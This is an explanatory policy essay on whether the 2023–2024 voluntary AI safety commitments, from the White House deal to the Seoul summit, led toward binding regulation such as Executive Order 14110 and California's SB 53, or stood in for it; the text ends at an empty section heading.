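# Were the 2023 voluntary AI deals a bridge to regulation or a substitute for it?

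## The 2023 deals and how to judge what they were for

In July and September 2023, fifteen artificial intelligence companies promised the United States government that they would test their most capable models for dangers, guard them against theft and publish reports on what the models could do. Canada, the G7 group of large democracies and the United Kingdom arranged their own deals that autumn, and a summit in Seoul produced a more demanding one in May 2024. These deals were voluntary, meaning that companies made the promises publicly at a government's request but had no legal duty to keep them.

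Officials in Washington and Ottawa described their deals as a bridge to regulation, while critics feared that the promises would replace it. A bridge covers the time until a binding rule on the same matters arrives, and helps bring that rule about. A substitute takes the place of a binding rule or makes one less likely. On the day a deal is signed, nobody can tell which it is, because either way the same companies are making the same promises without a law. Telling them apart requires knowing what happened next and why, and the reasons are harder to establish than the events.

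### The White House commitments

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet of 21 July 2023, lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September the White House announced eight more, namely Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed on 26 July 2024, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. All of them made the same eight promises, which appear in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In plain words, the companies agreed to:

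1. Red-team new models, which means trying to make them do harmful things, using both their own staff and outside experts. The dangers to look for include help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, help with hacking, control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and bias.
2. Share information with governments and with each other about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get round safeguards, through a forum that they would join or set up.
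3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs in order to run it, from hackers and from disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Build watermarks or similar markers that let people recognise AI-generated sound and images. (Written text falls outside this promise.)
6. Publish a report with each significant new model on its abilities, its limits, its proper and improper uses, and the results of safety tests.
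7. Give priority to research on harms to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anybody can see whether a company published a report with its new model, but almost any conduct is compatible with "prioritising research". The text contains no criteria for deciding when a company has done enough, so to score the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own. The differences between promises also matter when judging whether the deals were a bridge to regulation. A law can take over a promise with definite content, such as testing, securing weights or publishing reports.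 But no legislature was ever likely to order companies to detect cancer early, so the absence of such a law isn't evidence that the deals were either a bridge or a substitute.

The promises were narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text concerns particular models, it covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as that frontier. (A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level of its time.) The testing and reporting promises therefore excluded every model then on the market. The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, every later model more powerful than GPT-4 is covered, but if the frontier moves with the industry, only a model more powerful than all its rivals is.

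For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covers models more powerful than the best one the signing company itself has produced. This is probably because the July wording would have bound Adobe or Salesforce to very little, since they might never have built anything stronger than GPT-4. The September text also has more hedges than the July one. Companies must attend to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and the passages on red-teaming and information sharing now include a proviso about consistency with privacy laws, regulations and contracts. Later laws often avoid arguing over what counts as the frontier by setting a compute threshold, an amount of training computation (often 10^26 operations) above which the rule applies.

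### The expiry clause

Both versions state that companies "intend these voluntary commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same ..." That statement bears directly on whether the deal was a bridge.

This expiry clause makes the deal temporary on its face, since the promises lapse when the regulations come. But the clause names no law and sets no date. It doesn't say who decides whether a regulation covers "substantially the same issues", or whose regulations count. An act of Congress might qualify, and perhaps a state or European law. The clause also uses the verb "intend", which is weaker than "undertake". If no regulation ever comes, the promises stay in effect, so the wording could fit a permanent substitute as well as a bridge.

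The clause also doesn't require signatories to support the regulation that would release them from their promises, or even to refrain from opposing it. A company could keep all eight promises and still lobby against every AI bill in Congress. The clause doesn't cover regulation that takes effect and is later withdrawn, either. That soon happened, when President Biden's executive order on AI imposed some federal duties and his successor's administration rescinded it. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments when the order was rescinded.

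The White House used firmer language in a preface to the July text, calling the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", though that sentence was not in the list the companies accepted. The administration also announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, but it did not name a bill.

The deals carried no penalties. Wang and colleagues also see a design flaw in their lack of any mechanism for monitoring what companies did or telling the public about it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weak points in AI governance, argues that under both the White House and Seoul promises, companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and revise their promises alone, with no forum where they must justify a decision. The paper also acknowledges that these companies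 have invested more in safety than any law required. Neither the lack of outside accountability nor the extra investment shows whether the deals helped or hindered legislation.

### The other deals

Canada was the only government in this period to tie its deal to a particular bill. The Government of Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* contains measures for firms to apply "in advance of binding regulation" under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which was then before Parliament. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is vaguer and offers developers guidance to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and companies agreed at Bletchley Park to work together on testing new models before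 and after release.

| Deal | Date | Parties | Successor law in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | 27 September 2023 | Government of Canada and firms that choose to sign | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| G7 code of conduct | October 2023 | G7 governments; open to any developer of advanced AI | None, only future "regulatory approaches" |
| Bletchley testing agreement | 2 November 2023 | UK government as chair, nine other countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft | None |
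| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments; 16 organisations, later 20 | None |

The Seoul deal placed the heaviest demands on companies, though it was the least connected to legislation. Its text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level.

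A company first assesses a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains how it chose them. It describes the measures that will keep risk below those thresholds and the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Home governments may have a say in the thresholds "as appropriate", but the company sets them and decides whether a model has reached one.

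The signatories also reaffirmed the eight White House promises, nearly word for word, as "current best practices". The new text defines the frontier more broadly, to include models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so it also covers a company that only catches up with its rivals. It has no expiry clause. Companies may change their approach over time if they explain the change publicly, and nothing in the text refers to a future law. The promises began in July 2023 as a stopgap and ten months later had become a standing practice with no stated end. This may not have been planned, since companies with headquarters in half a dozen countries could hardly have agreed on a common successor law.

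### Four questions

Whether any of these deals was a bridge or a substitute depends on four things, which serve as the yardstick for each case:

1. Did the government announce a binding successor?
2. Did a binding rule on the same matters take effect, and is it in force on 4 December 2026?
3. Can one trace the rule to the deal, through its wording, the practices it requires or the arguments that people made for it?
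4. Did anyone use the deal as an argument against the rule?

An announcement is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. It shows what officials wanted, or what they wanted the public to think they wanted. A rule that takes effect is much better evidence, but rules can be short-lived, which is why the date is fixed. "The same matters" has to mean the checkable promises about testing, security and reporting. A law on AI in hiring decisions, for example, would not count, however strict it was.

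Tracing later rules back to the 2023 deals takes more care. The link is clear in the G7 code. Its passage on insider threats calls for protections like those that companies give "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", a phrase also found in the White House text of three months earlier. Inflection AI, which signed the July commitments, confirms in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them. Statutes seldom copy so openly, and more often the link is a shared practice. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a research group that evaluates AI models, compares company frameworks with California's Senate Bill 53. The law obliges large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" with thresholds for catastrophic risk, which is close to what companies had promised in Seoul.

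The law and the Seoul deal may resemble each other because both drew on the same earlier practice. METR had proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, eight months before Seoul. If both drew on that practice, California could have written much the same statute without the summit, and the resemblance doesn't show that the deal was a bridge. Still, the deal probably helped turn the habit of a few companies into something like an industry norm, which is easier to legislate than a new practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts at least twelve companies with frameworks and dates more than half of them to 2025, the year in which the Seoul deadline fell. This makes the deal a plausible contributor to the law, rather than its cause.

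Canada is a simpler example of how the order of events can mislead. The government introduced its AI bill in June 2022, fifteen months before the voluntary code. If Parliament had later passed the bill, the code would have looked like a bridge to the statute because it came first. But the code could not have prompted a bill that already existed. At most, it could have helped the bill pass. A bill's failure can mislead too, since bills can die because of an election, a hostile committee or a trade dispute. The failure shows that a deal was a substitute only if someone relied on the deal in opposing the bill.

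There is experimental evidence that such reliance happens. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. In a 2017 working paper of the same title, Malhotra and colleagues found the effect only when nearly all companies joined. The July 2023 deal came close to meeting that condition within the United States, since its signatories had made every model that the text lists as the frontier. But the experiments concerned pollution rather than AI, and they measured what people wanted rather than what legislatures do. A deal that a government arranges while announcing a law may also reassure people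 less than one that an industry sets up to avoid regulation.

The same deal can work differently in different places, partly because of participation and partly because of whether a regulator is ready to act. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, models firms that can regulate themselves under pressure from activists and the state. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays, and what firms gain from it depends on whether there is an active regulator. The Seoul text was the same for every signatory, but California's legislature later required much the same practice by statute, and in the European Union a code backed by the AI Act calls for similar risk thresholds. The United Kingdom, which co-hosted the summit, has no comparable statute.

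A single deal can be both a bridge and a substitute in the same jurisdiction. People in the experiments became somewhat less supportive of strict regulation, but they did not turn against regulation in general. If a legislature writes a deal's modest promises into law and then considers the matter settled, the deal has served as a bridge to a weak rule and a substitute for a strong one. The four questions therefore apply to each proposed rule separately, and the answers can differ between a bill that failed and a narrower one that passed.

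## What officials, companies and critics said in 2023

Most people who commented on the White House commitments in 2023 agreed that they were a first step, but disagreed about what should come next. Some wanted an act of Congress, while others would have settled for an executive order or another round of promises. These statements are weak evidence of what the deal was for, but many contain predictions that can be checked against later events.

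### What the government promised

When President Biden announced the deal on 21 July, he said that managing the risks of AI would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" (*Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He promised more executive action "in the weeks ahead" and said he would work with both parties on legislation, but gave no date for it. The day before, a White House official had told reporters that executive action was "where you'll see more of a government role" (The Washington Times, 2023).

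When eight more companies signed in September, the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". This is a weaker promise than it sounds, because "government action" covers anything a government does, while the expiry clause says the commitments will give way to regulation, meaning rules that companies have to obey. An executive order counts as government action, even if it mostly instructs federal agencies and a later president can revoke it. The same fact sheet lists, among the administration's other actions, a two-year competition to protect important software with AI and draft guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. Neither would require an AI company to test a model before releasing it.

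Officials predicted both "government action" and a law on testing, security and reporting. The first prediction was much safer because a president can act without Congress, but officials knew they needed the law too. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) reports that White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients and others said it would be hard to keep pace with the technology unless Congress passed stricter rules and paid for regulators. Zients also said the administration had to "figure out the next round of commitments as the technologies change". This suggests he expected to renew the promises for some time, which sounds less like a bridge. But an official who doubts that Congress will act soon has good reason to plan for more promises, even if he would prefer a law.

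A month before the deal, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had announced broad goals under the name "SAFE Innovation" and scheduled a series of "AI Insight Forums" for the autumn, where senators would hear from developers, scientists and national security experts. Committee chairs would still have to propose the actual bills, Axios (2023) reported. In his response to the July deal, *Majority Leader Schumer Statement On President Biden Securing Safety Commitments*, Schumer said that his framework would lead to legislation to "strengthen and expand the president's proposal". His prediction was more demanding than Biden's, because the law would have to build on the pledges and not merely come after them. Schumer hoped to pass a comprehensive framework in the "coming months", according to Axios. The end of that Congress, in January 2025, is a generous deadline for that goal.

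After the forums ended, Kak and Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that all nine had "functioned as a stalling tactic". They were criticizing the forums, not the pledges. If they are right, Congress was delayed by a process that was supposed to produce a law, and the voluntary deal may have had little to do with it.

Other senators were less enthusiastic about the deal itself. Ed Markey said it was essential that Congress take further legislative action, and Richard Blumenthal called the White House guidelines a sound start but "insufficient without new laws". Both were saying what was needed, not predicting what Congress would do, so the absence of a law can't refute them. Their statements imply that promises alone would leave serious dangers uncontrolled, and the companies' record in keeping the promises is evidence on that point. Mark Warner wrote to Biden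 that Congress was responsible for making laws, but in the same letter he asked the administration for commitments covering a wider range of products in the meantime.

### What the companies supported

The companies that signed also favoured regulation, though some only vaguely. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, the company's vice-president Anna Makanju said that the commitments would contribute "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers' existing discussion about new laws, but she didn't say that OpenAI wanted such laws. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told Bloomberg Government that the commitments "create a model for other governments to follow", which could just as well mean that other governments should arrange their own voluntary deals.

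The startup Inflection went a little further. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) describes the announcement as a "small but positive first step", a phrase its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, also used on Twitter. The company hoped voluntary measures would eventually lead to "comprehensive regulation", but it didn't describe what that should contain. The only law it explicitly requested was a ban on AI and chatbots in electioneering, which the eight promises didn't cover.

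Microsoft (2023) was far more specific, promising in a list of additional pledges to support a licensing regime for highly capable models. Licensing generally requires a company to get official permission before carrying on an activity, which is much stricter than anything in the White House text. On 12 September, the day the second group of companies signed, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) endorsed a framework by Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licensing under an independent oversight body. He called the White House commitments a strong foundation but added that "we also need laws and regulation that build on this foundation".

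Smith also said those laws should require developers of AI systems that control power grids and similar infrastructure to build in "safety brakes", which detect unintended behaviour and shut the system off. Operators would have to test these brakes periodically and run the systems only in licensed data centres. He suggested gradually writing a separate voluntary standard, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, into law. Congress could begin by requiring federal contractors to attest that they follow standards based on the framework, and extend the requirement later.

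Even Smith endorsed a framework rather than a bill. He noted that a "large variety of hugely important details" remained, and companies usually fight over those details. A company can sincerely favour licensing and still oppose every licensing bill because of its definitions or penalties, so general support for regulation predicts little about how a company will behave. Each company's response to particular bills on testing, security or reporting that came close to passing is more informative. The first such bill was in California.

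Companies had commercial reasons to welcome rules, too. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported that some experts and smaller competitors expected regulation to favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply. Daniel Marcous, co-founder of a tax software company, made a similar point in Fox Business' *Can AI companies be trusted to self-regulate under White House rules?* and added that market leaders had an interest in keeping "the exact requirements vague". Smith's proposal for licensed data centres would have suited Microsoft, which rents out data centres on a very large scale. These motives don't show that the support was insincere, and a law that companies back for selfish reasons still binds them, although they will probably find it easy to obey.

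### The argument for keeping the rules voluntary

Few people openly argued that the deal should replace legislation. Castro and Omaar, of the think tank Center for Data Innovation, came closest, soon after the July deal. They argued that "soft law", meaning promises and guidelines without legal force, suits a technology that changes quickly, because governments and companies can create and refine it much faster than statutes. They wanted the administration to keep adjusting the commitments with industry. They also used the deal to argue against binding rules in Europe, saying the administration should encourage the European Union to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations" like the proposed AI Act.

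The claim about speed has some support, since governments obtained the more demanding Seoul commitments only ten months after the White House list. But companies can also weaken voluntary promises quickly. Speed is equally a reason to use such promises as a bridge to regulation. European leaders took this view, according to Bloomberg Government, recognising that companies would need to make voluntary commitments until the AI Act was in place. They agreed with Castro and Omaar that promises are faster than laws, but disagreed about whether promises make laws unnecessary.

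Pete Erickson was blunter, telling Fox Business that a voluntary initiative was "exactly what industry should be doing right now to avoid draconian legislation". Erickson ran Modev, a firm that organises technology events and does consulting, and had no part in the deal. The same remark from a signatory would have been strong evidence for the substitute view. He also expected legislation anyway, in a form that would make industry, rather than the government, set standards.

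Two trade groups took a different public position and spoke of legislation to follow, though neither committed itself to a bill. Adam Kovacevich, chief executive of the technology group Chamber of Progress, told Fox Business that the deal was "not a permanent solution" and would protect people while Congress wrote the rules. BSA, a software group to which Microsoft belongs, looked forward to working with the administration and Congress "to enact legislation", according to Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft agree to follow a set of A.I* (2023).

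### What the critics feared

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute objected to how the White House made the deal, arguing in the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards* that "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" yields only promises that leave the companies' business models alone. She also said the commitments left out problems such as competition. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* lists other omissions, including privacy rights, disclosure of training data, payment for copyrighted work and AI's effect on jobs. If private bargaining also set the agenda for legislation, later laws on advanced AI would probably cover testing, security and reporting but omit those other subjects. That pattern would fit Kak's view but not prove it, because legislatures often deal with copyright or competition in separate laws.

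Other critics thought the promises would fail because nobody could enforce them. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) notes that the announcement included no way to hold companies accountable. Caitriona Fitzgerald, the privacy group's deputy director, called on Congress and federal regulators to impose "enforceable guardrails". James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said history would suggest that many technology companies don't live up to voluntary pledges "to act responsibly and support strong regulations". His prediction about safety promises needs to be tested separately from his prediction about lobbying.

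Steyer was thinking largely of the history of social media. Linda Griffin, who ran public policy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, drew the comparison at greater length in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023). She argued that governments had deferred to a few large companies during the rise of the internet and social media, and that those companies had ignored rules they wrote for themselves. Without penalties or a watchdog, she thought, the AI commitments were a "handshake agreement" that companies would very probably break. Biden had also cited the harm done by social media when he announced the deal, but he treated it as a reason to obtain safeguards early.

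Axios reported that companies' promises had stopped laws in the past. Lawmakers would propose a bill, companies would offer a new promise to show they could handle the problem themselves, and the bill would die. For example, Senator Amy Klobuchar had fought for the Honest Ads Act, a bill on online political advertising, before the platforms introduced their own transparency measures. But the article also blames party disputes, uninterested congressional leaders and intense lobbying for the failure of social media bills, so the precedent doesn't show that promises alone would have stopped them.

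On the day of the July announcement, Axios warned that the new pledges "could be used as a rationale to slow-walk harder-edged legislation". Members of Congress had recently introduced several bills that went much further than the pledges, including one on AI and biological dangers. White House officials anticipated the objection, and one told reporters that the commitments didn't negate the need for legislation. Confirming the warning would require evidence that a legislator, official or lobbyist cited the pledges as a reason to wait.

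### Support with conditions

Many commentators welcomed the deal but did not trust it to be enough. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, called it a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations" (Scharre, Depp and Fist, 2023, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). By that standard, the deal would fall short unless a law followed, even if companies kept every promise. His colleague Michael Depp observed that the administration's work on AI so far consisted mostly of "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks", and that going further would take Congress. Tim Fist wanted a way for companies to prove that they had met their commitments, especially in security, where measures that exist on paper may do little against real threats.

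Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, declined to predict whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, thought voluntary efforts showed that guardrails weren't "the end of the world" and taught companies how to organise themselves for governance. If so, a later law would be cheaper for companies to obey and harder for them to denounce as ruinous.

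Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, warned that "toothless self-regulation" would anger members of Congress and might provoke badly designed legislation. A law that followed the pledges might therefore be a response to either their success or their failure, which makes it harder to tell whether they were a bridge to regulation. Morar and Trivedi also noted that the expiry clause depended on American legislation that "may be a long time coming".

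Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy lab at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that a law would have passed without the deal. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), she argued that party politics and a preference for free markets so often block American AI legislation that the commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps". She had sounded more sceptical six days earlier, when she told Tech Brew that the companies wanted to help write "the test by which they will be graded" (*The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments*, 2023). The two views are consistent, since a weak deal can still be the best one available. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender also supposed that a divided Congress had left the White House with few options, but she concluded that officials merely wanted to look busy.

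If Nonnecke was right about Congress, the deal can't have been a substitute for a federal statute, because none was on offer. A partial check is whether any federal bill on testing, security or reporting came close to passing. Even if none did, the pledges themselves may have reduced the pressure for one. Malhotra and colleagues found this kind of effect in experiments on environmental programmes.

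Nonnecke also expected that a law forcing AI companies to open their data and models would spend years in court, whereas voluntary disclosure could begin immediately. She expected challenges similar to the one in *Washington Post v. McManus*, in which a court struck down a Maryland law that forced online platforms to publish data about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled speech and so violated the First Amendment. Any later statute that makes AI companies publish safety information tests this prediction.

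### When a broken promise becomes deception

The pledges were partly enforceable, although critics said nobody could enforce them. According to Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary on the July deal, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business conduct. Under the test in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means that it could affect what the consumer does. The FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary person, so a hedge that a contract lawyer would notice doesn't necessarily protect the company.

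If a company announces that outside experts will test its new models before release, some customers will choose its product partly for that reason. If it then releases a model that no outsider has tested, the FTC can argue that the announcement misled them. The agency has used this reasoning in numerous cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also told companies that sell access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

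Kelley Drye considered some of the White House promises definite enough to enforce immediately, including those to test for the listed risks and to report what models can and can't do. Nonnecke added that the promised tests and reports would produce documents the FTC could use as evidence. The states have nearly identical consumer laws, so a state attorney general could sue even if the FTC did not.

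But the FTC can use this power only to hold a company to what it has chosen to say. It can't use it to require a test that nobody promised, or to impose the same promise on a competitor that never signed. Vague promises, such as the one about research, are hard to enforce, so companies have a reason to promise less, or less clearly. Some definite promises may be hard to enforce too. Guarding model weights against spies protects the public, but it would be hard to show that customers chose a chatbot because of it.

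In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI companies that steer their models' answers in ways consumers wouldn't expect. According to Stanford Law School, a company would avoid a finding of deception by disclosing the steering "clearly and conspicuously". By the same logic, a company could announce that it no longer uses outside testers and then release untested models without deceiving anyone. A statute that required testing would prohibit this, even with disclosure. The FTC's power therefore isn't a binding rule on the same matters as the pledges, and Kelley Drye also said that it was no substitute for legislation.

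The First Amendment may further limit the FTC's power. TechFreedom (2026), a policy group, objected that the agency hadn't explained how the First Amendment would permit its proposed policy. The FTC has long policed commercial speech, which does no more than propose a sale and receives less protection than other speech. TechFreedom was writing about how companies shape their models' behaviour, but the distinction between commercial and other speech also matters for safety pledges. A safety promise on a product page looks like commercial speech, but a promise that an executive makes at the White House about how a whole industry should behave is closer to political speech, and a company could fight a case on that ground. Courts have had few chances to decide such questions because most of the FTC's privacy cases have ended in settlements.

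The FTC was already investigating OpenAI when the companies signed in July 2023. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed a much broader investigation into possible unfair or deceptive acts by OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may be comparing the companies' claims with their conduct. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Neither her article nor Engadget's connects the investigation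 to the 2023 pledges.

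## Executive Order 14110: federal duties imposed and revoked

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 101 days after the first seven companies made their pledges. An executive order can impose duties on private companies only under a power Congress has already granted. Most of this order concerned the government's own work, such as writing guidelines, commissioning studies and attracting AI specialists to the country, but Section 4.2 placed duties on the companies that train the most powerful models. That section was the closest the Biden administration came to turning the pledges into law.

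### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The act lets the president demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what industry can supply. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to use this power within 90 days.

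The Commerce Department explained how chatbots relate to military supply when it later proposed a detailed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal. Makers of aircraft, spy satellites and security software already build AI into their products. The department argued that if these companies are going to rely on the most capable models, the government needs to know who is developing the models, whether they behave reliably, whether an enemy could sabotage them and what an enemy could do with one. On this reasoning, a company's safety tests count as information about the defence industry. The argument is plausible, but it extends the act well beyond tanks and steel, and a company could have challenged it in court.

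The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives the order's definition of the models it covered, which it calls "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. Adding safeguards doesn't take a model out of the definition. A company can hardly know in advance whether an unfinished model will fit this description, so the order set numerical thresholds for use until Commerce defined its own:

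- more than 10^26 operations of training computation for most models;
- more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as much, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre, with fast connections between the machines.

A cluster running at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the general threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about twelve days. Real training takes longer because chips don't run at their theoretical maximum. The threshold for biology is probably lower because a specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

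A developer above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, how it protected that training from interference, who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them. It also had to report its red-teaming results and what it had done in response. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and on a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

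These duties required companies to report information but not to meet safety standards. Before NIST wrote its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. Commerce might later have read the section as requiring tests that followed the guidance, but that requirement isn't in the text. The order also set no minimum standard for protecting weights, so a company could have reported that its security was poor and still have complied.

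### Which promises the order took up

The order's interim list of dangers closely follows the White House commitments. Both include biological weapons, hacking, the control of outside systems and self-copying. The interim list omits chemical and radiological weapons. It also omits bias, although the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs.

| Promise of 2023 | What section 4 of the order required |
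|---|---|
| Red-team new models | Companies report test results to the government; NIST writes guidelines |
| Share information about dangers | Companies report to the government, but need not share with each other |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Companies report who holds the weights and how they protect them |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | Nothing |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Agencies study labelling methods and write guidance; nothing from companies |
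| Publish reports on new models | Nothing |
| Research harms to society | Nothing |
| Develop AI for large problems | Nothing |

Companies had pledged to protect their models' weights, but the order required them only to describe how they did so.

The order's definition of watermarking included text, which the companies' promise had left out, but its labelling requirements were modest. It told the Commerce Department to report on existing methods within 240 days and then write guidance. The only content that agencies would have to consider labelling was the government's own.

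Under the order, companies would report to Commerce in confidence, so officials would learn more about new models. The order did not require public reports on those models, so the public would still depend on what companies chose to release.

The order improved on the pledges in two ways. First, it covered every American developer above the threshold, whether or not it had signed the pledges. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* notes that Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, never publicly joined the 2023 deal. Second, the order replaced the July text's ambiguous "current industry frontier" with a number. But nearly a year later, Commerce judged that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Like the July pledges, the reporting duty was aimed at future models.

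### The survey, the rule and the institute

On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models of this kind. Companies had a federal duty to answer it, and the Federal Register notice of September 2024 refers to companies that had done so. But the survey collected information only once, while the order called for information "on an ongoing basis".

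On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, Commerce proposed its rule requiring regular reports. A company that decided in March to begin training a model above the threshold in August would have to notify the department by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered the following six months. Commerce would then send questions about the training, the weights and the safety tests, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. After that, it would have to report every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing to report.

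Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. This would have been a trivial burden for companies that could afford to train such models. The more serious objections concerned whom the rule covered. The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had defended soft law the year before, objected to the use of computing thresholds (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

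The comment period closed on 11 October. The rule was still unfinished in mid-November, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its copy (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Commerce had not finalised it when the administration left office.

NIST's work went faster, but it created no duties for developers. The order gave the agency 270 days to write a companion to its risk management framework on generative AI, a second companion on secure software development, and guidelines for red-teaming. NIST published the generative AI companion in July 2024, together with draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use models. The guidance would have mattered more under the reporting rule, which would have required companies to report their results in tests based on it.

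Commerce also set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop and run tests. In August 2024 the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The agreements let government staff examine a model, but only because the company had agreed. This access went further than the compulsory rule in section 4.2, which let the government demand the results of companies' own tests.

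### What ended in January 2025 and what survived

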